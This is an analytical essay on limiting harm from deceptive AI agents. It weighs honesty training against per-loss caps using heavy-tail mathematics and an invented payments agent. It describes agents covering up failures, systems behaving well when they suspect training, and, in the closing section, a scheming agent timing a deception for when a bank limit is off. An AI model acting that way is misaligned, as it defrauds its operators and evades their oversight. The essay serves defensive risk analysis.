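# Capping the Worst AI Deceptions versus Making Deception Rarer

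## Two ways to reduce the harm from AI deception

AI deception occurs when an AI system causes or maintains a false belief in someone, by statement, omission or concealment, in a way that serves an outcome the system is pursuing. It can do more harm when the system is an agent, with tools that let it run code, send messages or move money. Companies that build or use agents can respond in two ways. They can make deception rarer, mainly through training. They can also assume that some deception will still happen and limit the harm from any one case by restricting what the agent may do, keeping its actions reversible, isolating its environment, or requiring a person to approve irreversible steps.

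The choice between the two approaches matters most if a few deceptions cause most of the harm. Suppose one company's agent deceives it a hundred times a year, and each deception costs it $5,000. Another company's agent deceives it just as often, but ninety-nine of the deceptions cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million. Nearly all of the second company's loss comes from that one deception.

### What counts as deception

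The definition above follows Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*. An AI system behaves deceptively when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The system need not intend to deceive. Whether today's systems have beliefs, intentions or even goals is controversial, but an observer can study a pattern of false beliefs without settling that question.

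A later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), takes the same view and counts strategic silence as deception, along with false statements. It also gives three signs that separate deception from a mistake that happened to benefit the system. The misleading signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. Recurrence is hard to check for a deception that happens once a year, unless someone can recreate the situation and run the system through it many times.

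Suppose an AI agent that pays suppliers sends money to the wrong account. If it misread the invoice and reports what the invoice seemed to show, it has made an honest error. If its records show the mistake and it still reports the payment as correct so that the task counts as finished, it has deceived its employer. If it pays out more than company policy allows but logs the true amount, it has broken a rule without deceiving anyone. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists erroneous actions and unauthorised actions as separate risks, and either can happen without deception.

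Error and deception also call for different remedies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked models factual questions under pressure to say something false, then asked about the same facts neutrally to establish what each model "believed". It counted a lie when the answer given under pressure contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to get more facts right (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but it remains true that a system can know more and still mislead. The test also leaves out omissions, so it measures something narrower than deception.

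AI deception comes in two forms. In scheming, a system hides a goal of its own and chooses when to deceive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that a system trying to disempower people would hardly benefit from announcing its plan, though the paper also doubts that training produces such goals. Other deception is frequent and incoherent, as when an agent covers up one failed step and admits the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned and acted, and they expect failures that look more like industrial accidents than plots. They measured errors in general, not deception. A schemer would wait for a high-stakes moment, while incoherent deception can occur during any task, including a high-stakes one.

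### Rate, severity and total harm

The rate is the share of tasks in which an AI system deceives. Severity is the loss that one deception causes. Total harm over a year is the number of deceptions times their average severity. IMDA similarly divides risk into likelihood and impact, and lists factors for each. An agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task raise the likelihood, while the scope of its actions and the difficulty of reversing them raise the impact. Access to external systems is a factor in both.

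Halving the number of deceptions reduces the total loss as much as halving the average loss does. Making deception rarer prevents small and large deceptions alike, provided that the measure works equally well on both, while a cap on the loss from each deception reduces only the large losses.

The first imaginary company loses $500,000 a year in cases of $5,000 each. Halving its rate of deception saves $250,000, while limiting losses to $100,000 per case saves nothing because every case is already below the limit. The second company loses $10,099,000 a year, including $10 million from a single case. Halving its rate of deception halves the loss on average, but in any given year there is an even chance that the $10 million case still occurs. A limit of $100,000 per case reduces the year's total to $199,000.

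### Heights and wealth

Statisticians call losses like the second company's heavy-tailed, meaning that the largest few make up much of the total. The severity tail is the set of rare deceptions that cause these largest losses.

Human height has no heavy tail. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman compares the tallest and shortest adult men on record, who were 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The ratio of the largest to the smallest population among American towns and cities is at least 150,000. Personal wealth is heavy-tailed, like city populations. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, illustrates the difference with pairs of people picked at random. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unusual, most probably each is about 2.05 metres tall. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is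 about $35,999,000 and $1,000, rather than $18 million each.

The tail index, α, measures how fast large losses become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail. In the simplest case, a Pareto distribution, each tenfold increase in a loss threshold makes losses above it a hundred times rarer when α is 2, ten times rarer when α is 1, and only about three times rarer when α is 0.5. When α is 0.5, a single observation in a large sample accounts on average for about half of the total, according to *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021). According to Newman, most power laws in nature have an α between 1 and 2 (his own exponent is one higher because he fits a different curve).

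When the index is 1 or below, the average loss has no finite value unless losses have a ceiling. Sooner or later a new loss is large enough to pull the running average up again, so it never settles. Even when the index is somewhat above 1, the average is a poor guide to a typical loss. For example, a fifth of the people owning four-fifths of the land corresponds to an index of about 1.13, and Taleb points out that about 92% of observations then lie below the true average. A company that judged its agent by a typical deception would therefore badly underestimate how much the agent's deceptions cost it.

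Taleb also draws a practical rule from this. An ordinary plane crash kills perhaps 100 to 400 people, and safety managers rightly try to make crashes less frequent. If a single crash could kill everyone who has ever flown, he argues, they should stop counting crashes and work on reducing the harm one would do. Applied to AI, the rule favours limiting damage wherever losses from deception are distributed more like wealth, where a few extreme cases can dominate the total, than like height. But the rule only helps choose whether to target frequency or severity. The thought experiment leaves out what either measure would cost and the possibility that a limit on damage fails when it is needed.

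### The two families of safeguard

A rate-lowering safeguard makes deception less frequent. In honesty training, for example, the developer gives a model many practice tasks, rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish a task and penalising it for falsely claiming success.

A tail-capping safeguard limits how much one deception can cost. The largest loss that it allows one deception to cause is the cap. Four tools belong here:

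- Permission limits restrict what an agent is able to do. The bank rejects any transfer above a fixed sum that comes from the agent's account, whatever the agent has told its employer.
- Reversibility requirements keep a way back open. The company holds each payment for a day before the money leaves, so that staff who discover a false report can still cancel it.
- Containment closes the agent into an environment with few connections to anything else. It shrinks the blast radius, meaning everything the agent could damage with the access it holds. An agent that works on a copy of the accounts cannot corrupt the accounts themselves.
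- Human approval makes the agent wait for a person before an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives financial transfers and the deletion of records as examples.

Approval can either prevent a loss, as making deception rarer would, or cap it. Suppose an agent uses a false statement to support a request to send a supplier $400,000. If the approver refuses, there is no loss. If the approver releases a first instalment of $20,000, the loss is capped at that amount. IMDA provides for both uses. An approver may reject an action or edit the plan behind it, and a company may ask for approval only above a set amount. In both cases, unlike a transfer limit at the bank, approval depends partly on information from the agent, which a deceptive agent would falsify.

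Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research about loss of control over AI, would begin with limits because models' capabilities and inclinations are poorly understood. An organisation can decide today where it deploys a system and what the system may access, without waiting for that understanding to improve. This is a good argument for starting with caps, but not for trusting them indefinitely. The same researchers expect economic pressure to push companies to grant systems more permissions, and they warn that a highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

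Companies already use these tools widely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Anthropic's model made these classifications, and the data covered only Anthropic's traffic, not what happened further along in its customers' systems.

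If roughly 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a company could require approval for all of them and still let its agents take more than 99% of their actions without it. But that would still mean about 8,000 approvals per million actions, and the rate varies widely between jobs. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that pays bills takes an irreversible action almost every time it does its job.

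Caps also make AI agents less useful. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests by how severe and how reversible a mistake would be, and by how realistic human review would be. Its agent handles 60% of the requests without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments. The cap means Dayos forgoes whatever the agent might have saved it on that 10%.

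### A payments agent

To compare the two approaches exactly, this section uses an invented company whose payments agent carries out 1 million tasks a year and deceives in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 times a year. Each deception causes a loss of at least $1,000, and the company can cap the loss from any one deception at $100,000. Without the cap, the most anyone could lose from one deception is $1 trillion. This is absurdly high for a single firm, but the average loss needs some ceiling to stay finite for every value of the tail index.

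If the $100,000 cap always holds, the agent's 100 deceptions a year can cost at most $10 million. The cap saves more when the tail of losses is heavier. If α is 2, only about one deception in 10,000 would cost more than $100,000 without the cap, or about one a century at this agent's rate. If α is 1, there would be about one such loss a year. If α is 0.5, there would be about ten a year, and some would be enormous.

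The two families can be compared using the break-even cut, which is the reduction in the rate of deception that lowers expected loss as much as a given cap does. If the break-even cut is 30%, decent training may match the cap, but if it is 99.9%, training has to be nearly perfect. Real caps also have leaks, cases in which the safeguard fails and the full loss occurs, and the probability of a leak, q, can remove much of the cap's advantage.

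Both families have drawbacks. Honesty training takes money and skilled work, holding payments annoys suppliers, approvals take staff time, and a tightly restricted agent does less of the work the company bought it for. Given fixed limits on money, effort and lost usefulness, which family should come first, and what does the answer depend on?

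## The mathematics of a perfect cap and a lower rate

The comparison is exact if the cap never fails and training reduces deceptions of every size by the same proportion. Halving the rate would then halve the number of both $1,000 and $10 million deceptions. Real caps sometimes fail, and training may miss the most costly deceptions, but this section starts with the ideal case because it shows how much benefit can be lost when a safeguard falls short.

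### Self-insurance and self-protection

Economists have studied the same choice for half a century. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) called spending that makes a possible loss smaller "self-insurance" and spending that makes it less likely "self-protection". *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey of later research, gives the examples of sprinklers, which reduce what a fire destroys, and stronger locks, which make a burglary less likely. Good brakes, another of its examples, do both, since they prevent some car accidents and make others less severe. In these terms, a transfer limit on a payments agent is self-insurance and honesty training is self-protection. Human approval can be either, since it can prevent a loss or cap it.

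Ehrlich and Becker also found that ordinary insurance affects the two kinds of spending differently. Someone who can buy cheap insurance has less reason to spend on making losses smaller, because the insurer already covers them. But the same insurance can lead that person to spend more on making losses rarer, depending on how likely the loss is. A company whose insurer would reimburse a fraudulent $10 million transfer therefore gains less from capping its agent's transfers than an uninsured company would, although the insurer would gain a good deal.

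A small example shows the difference between making a loss smaller and making it rarer. A company has $200,000 and a 1% chance of losing half of it, so its expected loss, the average over many repetitions, is $1,000. For $500 it can halve either the size of the loss or its chance. Either option lowers the expected loss by $500, exactly what it costs. But if the loss happens, the company has $149,500 left if it paid to halve the size and $99,500 if it paid to halve the chance, which is $500 less than if it had done nothing.

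Boyer and Dionne (1983), in *Riscophobie et étalement à moyenne constante*, showed that a risk-averse decision-maker always prefers reducing the size of a loss to reducing its probability when both changes lower the average loss by the same amount. This favours a cap over a training programme when the two would reduce average losses equally. The result does not help when the reductions differ, and for AI deception they may differ enormously.

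Greater risk aversion always raises spending on self-insurance, but it can raise or lower spending on self-protection. *Self-insurance, self-protection and increased risk aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1985) compares people who face the same possible loss but differ in how much they dislike risk. Self-insurance leaves them with less money if no loss occurs and more if one does, which is when a more risk-averse person values extra money most. Self-protection leaves them with less money in either case. It makes the bad outcome less likely but slightly worse, as with the company left with $99,500, and a very risk-averse person may dislike the worse outcome enough to spend less on self-protection.

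The effect depends partly on how likely the loss was at the start. With a quadratic utility function, a simple model of preferences, Dionne and Eeckhoudt found that greater risk aversion raises self-protection when the initial probability is below one half and lowers it when the probability is above one half. Roughly, this is because the variance of the outcome is greatest when the loss is as likely as not, so making an unlikely loss rarer reduces the variance, while making a near-certain loss a little less likely increases it. Later work, which Courbage and colleagues review, replaced one half with a threshold that varies with a person's preferences. A catastrophic deception is presumably unlikely in any given year, so a company's fear of catastrophe would usually be a reason to spend more on training as well as on caps. The 1985 result matters more for losses that a company expects most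 years.

Many of these models also assume that the cost of prevention and the possible loss come at the same time. Under that assumption, people whom economists call prudent, meaning that they save more when their future is uncertain, spend less on self-protection than a risk-neutral person would if the chance of loss is about one half, because they prefer to keep the money as a reserve. The effect reverses in a two-period model described by Courbage and colleagues, where the cost comes first and the risk later. The two-period model fits honesty training better, since the developer pays for the training before the agent starts work.

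Bleichrodt (2022) finds in *The prevention puzzle* that fifty years of research on Ehrlich and Becker's model of self-protection has yielded few clear predictions to guide policy. The basic model is also hard to apply to AI deception because it allows a loss of only one size, whereas deceptions vary from trivial to ruinous. The value of a cap depends on how often deceptions exceed it and by how much.

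### The average loss from one deception

The figures from here on are original arithmetic for the invented payments company, not published estimates. Let m be the smallest loss that a deception can cause ($1,000), M the cap ($100,000) and α the tail index. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds an amount x is

(m/x)^α

for any x above m. With α at 1.5, for example, the chance of a loss above $100,000 is (1/100)^1.5, or one in a thousand.

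The average loss is easiest to find by counting dollars. A loss of $5,000 includes a first dollar, a second dollar and so on up to the five-thousandth. The average loss is therefore the sum, over every dollar from the first upwards, of the chance that a loss reaches that dollar. When α is above 1, the sum breaks up as follows:

- Every loss includes the dollars up to m, so they contribute m.
- The dollars between m and M contribute m/(α−1) × [1 − (m/M)^(α−1)].
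- The dollars above M contribute m/(α−1) × (m/M)^(α−1).

Together they come to αm/(α−1), the expected loss without a cap. A perfect cap removes the dollars above M and leaves the rest. Dividing the amount removed by the whole expected loss gives the share that the cap saves:

(1/α) × (m/M)^(α−1)

This share is also the break-even cut in the number of deceptions, because lowering the average loss by 20% does exactly as much good as preventing 20% of the deceptions.

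### What a $100,000 cap is worth

For the payments agent, m/M is 1/100. If α is 2, the cap removes 0.5% of expected loss, so training would match it by preventing one deception in 200. To match the cap, training would have to prevent 6.7% of deceptions if α is 1.5 and 57% if α is 1.1.

The cap saves little at higher values of α because losses rarely exceed it, and those that do are not far above it. When α is 2, only one deception in 10,000 costs more than $100,000, and the excess averages another $100,000. The cap therefore saves an average of $10 per deception, out of an expected loss of $2,000. When α is 1.1, about one deception in 160 exceeds the cap, by an average of $1 million, and the cap saves about $6,300 of the expected $11,000.

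With 100 deceptions a year and α = 2, the cap saves the company an average of $1,000 a year, while halving the rate saves $100,000. If holding large payments for checks took more than a few days of staff time, the cap would cost more than it saved.

Halving the rate saves more than this cap unless α is below about 1.125. Newman put α between 1 and 2 for most power laws in nature, and halving the rate saves more across nearly all of that range. It would save more even if a fifth of the deceptions caused four-fifths of the losses. So a company that knows only that its losses are heavy-tailed can't tell which safeguard to prefer. It also needs to know how heavy the tail is and how much its developers can cut the rate.

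A lower cap removes more of the expected loss. A $10,000 cap would remove 5% of it when α is 2, 21% when α is 1.5 and 72% when α is 1.1. A cap at the smallest loss, $1,000, would remove a share of 1/α, which is half when α is 2. When α is above 2, halving the rate removes more expected loss than any cap of $1,000 or higher. An agent that could never put more than $1,000 at risk would also be of little use for paying suppliers.

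These formulas assume that losses have no upper limit, but the payments example has a ceiling of $1 trillion. The ceiling makes no visible difference when α is 1.5 or 2. When α is 1.1, it lowers the break-even cut from 57% to 52%. It also lowers the value of α at which the cap equals a halved rate, from 1.125 to about 1.11.

### Limiting a loss and blocking it

The calculation so far assumes that a deception that would have cost $400,000 still costs $100,000 under the cap. This is correct if the company pays in instalments and stops after the first. If a bank rejects any transfer above $100,000, the assumption overstates the loss, because no money leaves the account.

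If the cap blocks the event altogether, the company saves the first $100,000 of each large loss as well as the excess. The share of expected loss removed rises to

(m/M)^(α−1)

which is α times as much as before. The break-even cut becomes 1% when α is 2, 10% when α is 1.5 and 63% when α is 1.1, and blocking beats a halved rate when α is below about 1.15.

When the tail is heavy, which is when caps matter most, blocking large losses entirely saves proportionally little more than trimming them to the cap. When α is 1.1, a loss that exceeds $100,000 averages $1.1 million, so a cap of $100,000 that only trims losses already removes most of it. The formula also overstates the benefit of blocking, since an agent whose large transfer fails may still do some damage with a smaller one. A company facing a heavy tail can therefore choose between the two kinds of limit largely on convenience.

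### When the tail index is below 1

Below an index of 1, where only the ceiling keeps the average loss finite, the comparison turns in favour of the cap. For any limit L on the loss from one deception, the expected loss when α is below 1 is

m + m/(1−α) × [(L/m)^(1−α) − 1]

The same formula gives the expected loss per deception under the ceiling and under the cap. With α at 0.8 and L at the $1 trillion ceiling, it is about 311 times m, or $311,000. With L at the $100,000 cap, it is about 8.6 times m, or $8,600. To reduce the expected yearly loss as much by training alone, the developer would have to make deception 36 times rarer, from 100 cases a year to fewer than three, which is a break-even cut of 97%.

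Much of this advantage comes from the assumed ceiling on losses. A ceiling of $1 billion, which is more realistic for one company, lowers the uncapped expected loss to about $75,000, and the cap then reduces the expected loss as much as a ninefold cut in the rate would. With a ceiling of $10 million, the cap is equivalent to roughly a threefold cut. The cap still beats halving the rate in every case, but anyone who claims it is equivalent to a thirtyfold cut has to defend an assumption about the largest possible loss.

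With a tail this heavy and a ceiling of $1 trillion, even a loose cap could remove more than 90% of the company's expected loss while leaving nearly all its ordinary payments alone. A cap of $1 million would reduce the expected loss about as much as a 20-fold cut in the rate, and a cap of $10 million about as much as an 11-fold cut. When α is 2, by contrast, a cap of $1 million would remove only 0.05% of the expected loss.

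In practice a company would not know its tail index α and could estimate it only roughly from loss records. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that α is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 0.8. Its expected loss per deception is then about $33,000 without the cap and $2,600 with it, so the break-even cut is 92%. Almost all of the expected loss comes from the unlikely heavy tail, and the cap removes nearly all of that part. With a ceiling of $1 billion, the break-even cut would be about 72%. Uncertainty about the tail therefore favours the cap more than the company's best guess of α would suggest.

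How much each safeguard saves also depends on which one a company adopts first. With α at 0.8 and the $1 trillion ceiling, training that halves the rate saves about $15.6 million a year if there is no cap, but only about $430,000 if the cap is already in place. If the training cost $1 million a year, it would repay itself many times over without the cap, but it would lose money once the cap was in place. When α is 2, the cap hardly affects the value of training because the cap removes so little of the loss.

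### Average loss and the chance of disaster

The $311,000 average is an odd number to plan around. At 100 deceptions a year, it implies an annual loss of $31 million, but only about one year in 40 would cost that much. About three-quarters of the average comes from the part of any loss beyond the first $1 billion, and the agent would cause a loss that large roughly once in 630 years. Most companies would want to know something simpler, such as how likely the agent is to ruin them this year.

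Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, similarly argues that AI safety research as a whole should try to bound the worst outcomes, because a system's high average performance can hide rare, severe failures. A success rate of 99.9%, which most AI researchers might consider excellent, leaves 0.1% of cases that could include a catastrophe. The invented payments agent is honest in 99.99% of its tasks, but deception in the remaining 0.01% could still bankrupt its employer.

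Suppose a single loss above $10 million would bankrupt the company. With α at 0.8, each deception has about a 0.06% chance of causing such a loss, so 100 deceptions a year carry a yearly chance of about 6%. Halving the rate reduces that to about 3%, and a thirtyfold cut reduces it to about 0.2%. A perfect cap of $100,000 reduces it to zero.

The table gives both measures for a range of tail indices, assuming 100 deceptions a year. The rows for indices above 1 leave out the $1 trillion ceiling.

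| Tail index (α) | Expected loss per deception, no cap | Expected loss per deception, $100,000 cap | Break-even cut | Yearly chance of a single loss above $10 million, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,000 | $1,990 | 0.5% | 0.0001% |
| 1.5 | $3,000 | $2,800 | 6.7% | 0.01% |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | $4,700 | 57% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | $311,000 | $8,600 | 97% | 6% |
| 0.5 | $63 million | $19,000 | 99.97% | 63% |

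Which safeguard is better can depend on which of the two measures is used. When α is 1.1, making deception three times rarer would cut expected loss by 67%, compared with 57% for the cap. But the company would still have about a 1 in 750 chance each year of losing more than $10 million at once, a risk the cap would eliminate. A company with small reserves might reasonably choose the cap even though its expected loss would be higher.

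The value of eliminating a risk depends on its size. When α is 1.5, a single deception would cost the company more than $10 million about once in 10,000 years without the cap. The cap eliminates that risk but slows payments, and few companies would choose it if they could halve their everyday losses instead.

The result also depends on how much the company can afford to lose. A $100,000 cap doesn't protect a firm with $50,000 in reserves from bankruptcy, because it still allows a loss of $60,000, which would bankrupt the firm. Making deception rarer does reduce that risk. To prevent bankruptcy, the company has to set the cap below the loss that would cause it, which for a small firm may mean an agent that can hardly pay anyone.

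Other industries have accepted small risks of disaster. Navaie cites the American aviation authority's design target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In principle, enough honesty training could meet a similar target for AI deception. But Navaie uses the number only as an analogy, because AI alignment lacks aviation's accident statistics and well-defined types of failure. A company could hardly show that its agent's chance of a ruinous deception was one in a billion, but it can check that its bank rejects transfers above $100,000.

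### The worst loss in a typical year

The chance of a disaster and the worst loss in an ordinary year are different things, and a rate cut does much better on the ordinary year. Among n deceptions, the typical worst loss is roughly the amount that one deception in n exceeds. Setting n × (m/x)^α equal to 1 and solving for x gives

m × n^(1/α)

With 100 deceptions a year, this comes to about $10,000 when α is 2, $316,000 when α is 0.8 and $10 million when α is 0.5.

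Because of the exponent 1/α, cutting the rate of deception reduces the typical worst loss more when the tail is heavier. Halving the number of deceptions lowers that loss by about 29% when α is 2, by 58% when α is 0.8 and by 75% when α is 0.5. This is because each extra deception is another draw from the distribution, and with a heavier tail that draw is more likely to produce a loss far larger than all the others.

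Cutting the rate can help even when losses have heavy tails. With α at 0.8, a 60% cut lowers the typical worst loss of the year to about $100,000, the level of the cap, and a thirtyfold cut lowers it to about $4,500. A manager comparing the company's books over a few years would probably conclude that the training had worked better than a cap.

But the manager would be looking at too short a period. With deception thirty times rarer, the agent deceives about 100 times in thirty years, as many times as it used to in one year. The typical worst loss over those thirty years is again $316,000, and the chance of a loss above $10 million is again about 6%, so a rate cut postpones the large losses. Postponement may be nearly as good as prevention for a company that expects to replace its agent within two years, but not for a society that will run such agents indefinitely.

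### Capped losses that add up

A cap limits the loss from each deception but not the number of deceptions, so the payments agent's capped losses could in principle still add up to $10 million a year, as much as the single loss the company feared.

If the deceptions are independent, this will not happen. With α at 0.8, only one deception in 40 reaches the cap. The expected total is about $856,000 a year, and the actual total would fall within $190,000 of that in roughly two years out of three. The company could budget for these losses as a shop budgets for theft, which it could not do without the cap.

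An agent's deceptions may well not be independent, since deception tends to recur in similar situations. An agent that gets payments through with a false report might send the same report every week. The cap still helps, because a hundred losses of $100,000 take time to accumulate. If staff notice after the tenth, the damage stops at $1 million. Without a cap, the first deception could cost more than that before anyone had a chance to notice it.

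Deceptions may also occur at many companies at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), three providers supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses across many customers. If 1,000 companies use the same model and a flaw in it causes each of them one loss at the $100,000 cap, the total loss is $100 million even though no single loss exceeds the cap. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track their total exposure to it across all policies. They also think that the most severe AI incidents are becoming worse, though that would matter less if the cap held.

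Training has an advantage against losses of this kind because a developer that makes its model more honest lowers the rate of deception for all its customers, whereas each customer has to set up and maintain its own caps. In the example of the 1,000 companies, fixing the model could prevent the entire $100 million loss, while a single company's cap could only limit that company's share.

A company can limit its total losses by capping the sum its agent may pay out in a month. This is much more restrictive than a cap on each payment, because honest payments use up the allowance too. An agent that properly pays suppliers $4 million a month needs an allowance of at least $4 million, and a dishonest agent could misuse all of it. Making deception rarer reduces total losses without restricting honest payments. If the company trusts its cap on each payment so much that it gives the agent 36 times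 as much work, with the same rate of deception, its expected loss at α = 0.8 returns to the $31 million a year it faced before it had a cap.

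## Imperfect safeguards and a deceiver that chooses its moment

The payments company's cap matches a 36-fold cut in the rate of deception only if the cap never fails and training removes large and small deceptions in equal proportion. Both assumptions may be false in practice, and an agent that deceives deliberately might look for occasions when the cap has failed.

### Caps that leak

When a cap leaks, the deception causes its full loss. If the leak probability is q, the expected loss from one deception is

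(1 − q) × capped loss + q × uncapped loss

For the payments agent with α at 0.8 and a $1 trillion ceiling, the average loss is about $8,600 with the cap and about $311,000 without it. If one deception in a hundred escapes the cap, the average rises to about $11,600 and the cap's benefit falls from 36-fold to about 27-fold. If one in ten escapes, the average is about $39,000 and the benefit is only 8-fold. An escape rate of just 3% halves the benefit, because an uncapped deception costs much more on average than a capped one.

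The damage from a leak looks smaller as a share of total expected loss. In this example, a perfect cap prevents 97% of expected loss, and a cap with a 10% leak still prevents 88%. When α is 1.1, a 10% leak lowers the break-even cut in the deception rate from 57% to 52%, so the leaky cap still does slightly better than halving the rate.

Training is also worth more when the cap leaks. The $1 million training programme that would lose money alongside a perfect cap pays for itself if the cap leaks more than about 4% of the time.

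The chance of disaster is simpler to compare. Without a cap, the agent has about a 6% chance each year of causing a single loss above $10 million. With a cap, such a loss can occur only through a leak, so the chance is about 6% times q. Making deception k times rarer divides the chance by k. The leaking cap is therefore better only if q is below 1/k. A cap that fails one time in three is still better than halving the rate of deception, but a cap has to fail less than about 3% of the time to beat a thirtyfold cut.

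The two benefits multiply if the chance of a leak doesn't depend on how often the AI deceives. A cap that leaks 1% of the time and a tenfold cut in deception together reduce the yearly chance of disaster a thousandfold, from 6% to 0.006%. But training may remove the clumsy deceptions and leave the ones most likely to get past the cap. Suppose it cuts deceptions from 100 a year to 10, but the average chance that a deception leaks rises from 1% to 10%. The company would then average one leak a year, the same as without the training.

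### Very small leak probabilities

A supplier of payment software might claim that its limit fails once in a million attempts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a buyer should not take such a number at face value. An analysis gives the probability of a failure on the condition that the analysis is sound. If X is the failure and A means that the argument is sound, the probability the buyer needs is

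P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

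The same reasoning applies to the transfer limit. If the supplier's analysis has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed limit would fail one time in ten, q is about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the supplier's claim, and it would hardly change if the supplier claimed one in a billion.

One in a thousand may even be too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it could not destroy the Earth. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, but nobody had known beforehand that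 it would be. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, for which one physicist spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small gives almost no information about the risk, because the chance of an error in the reasoning is so much larger.

An unknown error could just as well lower a moderate probability as raise it, but if the claimed probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. One objection is that no argument could ever remove the doubt. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can shrink it, since all of them would have to be wrong at once. The company could similarly add a second limit in its accounting software, built by a different supplier from the bank's. Two limits that each fail once in 10,000 attempts would fail together once in 100 million if their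 failures were independent, though the company would need a good reason to believe that they were.

A company can also test a limit directly. If it attempts about 300 transfers above the limit and all are rejected, it can be 95% confident that the leak probability is below 1%. To be as confident that the probability is below one in a million, it would need about 3 million attempts, all rejected, and the result would cover only the kinds of failure it tested.

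For the payments company, the cap's benefit is about 36-fold whether the leak probability is one in a million or one in 10,000, so the difference has no practical importance. It matters when one leak could harm a great many people. The same doubt applies to a developer's claim that its model almost never deceives, and the developer cannot check that claim by sending a few hundred test payments.

### Training that misses the worst cases

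Training may remove common deceptions and miss rare ones. In a Pareto distribution without a ceiling, the worst fraction p of deceptions causes a share of expected loss equal to

p^(1 − 1/α)

The table applies this to the worst 1%. For α = 0.8 it uses the $1 trillion ceiling.

| Tail index (α) | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% | Fall in expected loss if training removes the other 99% |
|---|---|---|
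| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 78% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 97% | 3% |

A developer could truthfully report that its model deceives a hundred times less often even if its customers' expected losses had fallen by only a third, or hardly at all, and their chance of losing more than $10 million had not changed.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, developers usually train AI systems for good average performance, which may do little to control rare events that cause great harm. One remedy is adversarial training, in which a team searches for inputs that make the system behave catastrophically and trains it until they no longer do. But if such inputs are rare enough, the team may not find any. Users may later try inputs the team never considered, or search harder than the team did. A deceptive system might also behave well whenever it suspects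 it is in training.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, prefers to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an example. In one of its illustrations, a system triggers a catastrophe detector only when twenty conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a hundred. If the conditions are independent, all twenty hold with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. Such an estimate could in principle expose a deceptive system. A deceptive system would occasionally mistake real use for training or training for real use, so it would have a higher probability of catastrophic behaviour than an honest one. When the center described its methods, they had not beaten an existing sampling technique in its experiments. An estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ would also depend on the conditions being independent, the kind of assumption that Ord and colleagues advise checking first.

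A cap is most useful against the deceptions that training misses. When α is 1.1, the payments agent's 100 deceptions cost an expected $1.1 million a year. Training that removes all but the worst 1% lowers this to about $724,000, and a perfect $100,000 cap alone lowers it to about $469,000. Using both lowers it to about $93,000.

Selective training can also work in the developer's favour. If training removed only the worst 1% of deceptions, the agent would still deceive 99 times a year, but at α = 1.1 expected loss would fall by 66%. The developer would have to know which tasks could lead to the largest losses and create realistic versions of them for training. This is feasible for large payments but difficult for dangers nobody has thought of.

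### Waiting for a moment when the cap is down

The calculations so far treat the size of each loss as a random draw. This may be reasonable for an agent that covers up its mistakes as they happen. A scheming agent could choose when to deceive, so the average leak probability would be a poor guide. Suppose the bank's limit is off for one hour a month. A deception at a random time has about a 1 in 730 chance of falling within that hour. An agent that could tell when the limit was off might wait for that hour and then try to move as much money as possible.

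Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model a similar choice for a government with a secret way into a rival's computers. If the government uses the method now, the rival may discover the method. If it waits, the rival may fix the weakness anyway. "Stealth" is the chance that the method survives being used, and "persistence" is the chance that it survives a period without use. Waiting is the better choice when stealth is low, persistence is high and the stakes are occasionally very large.

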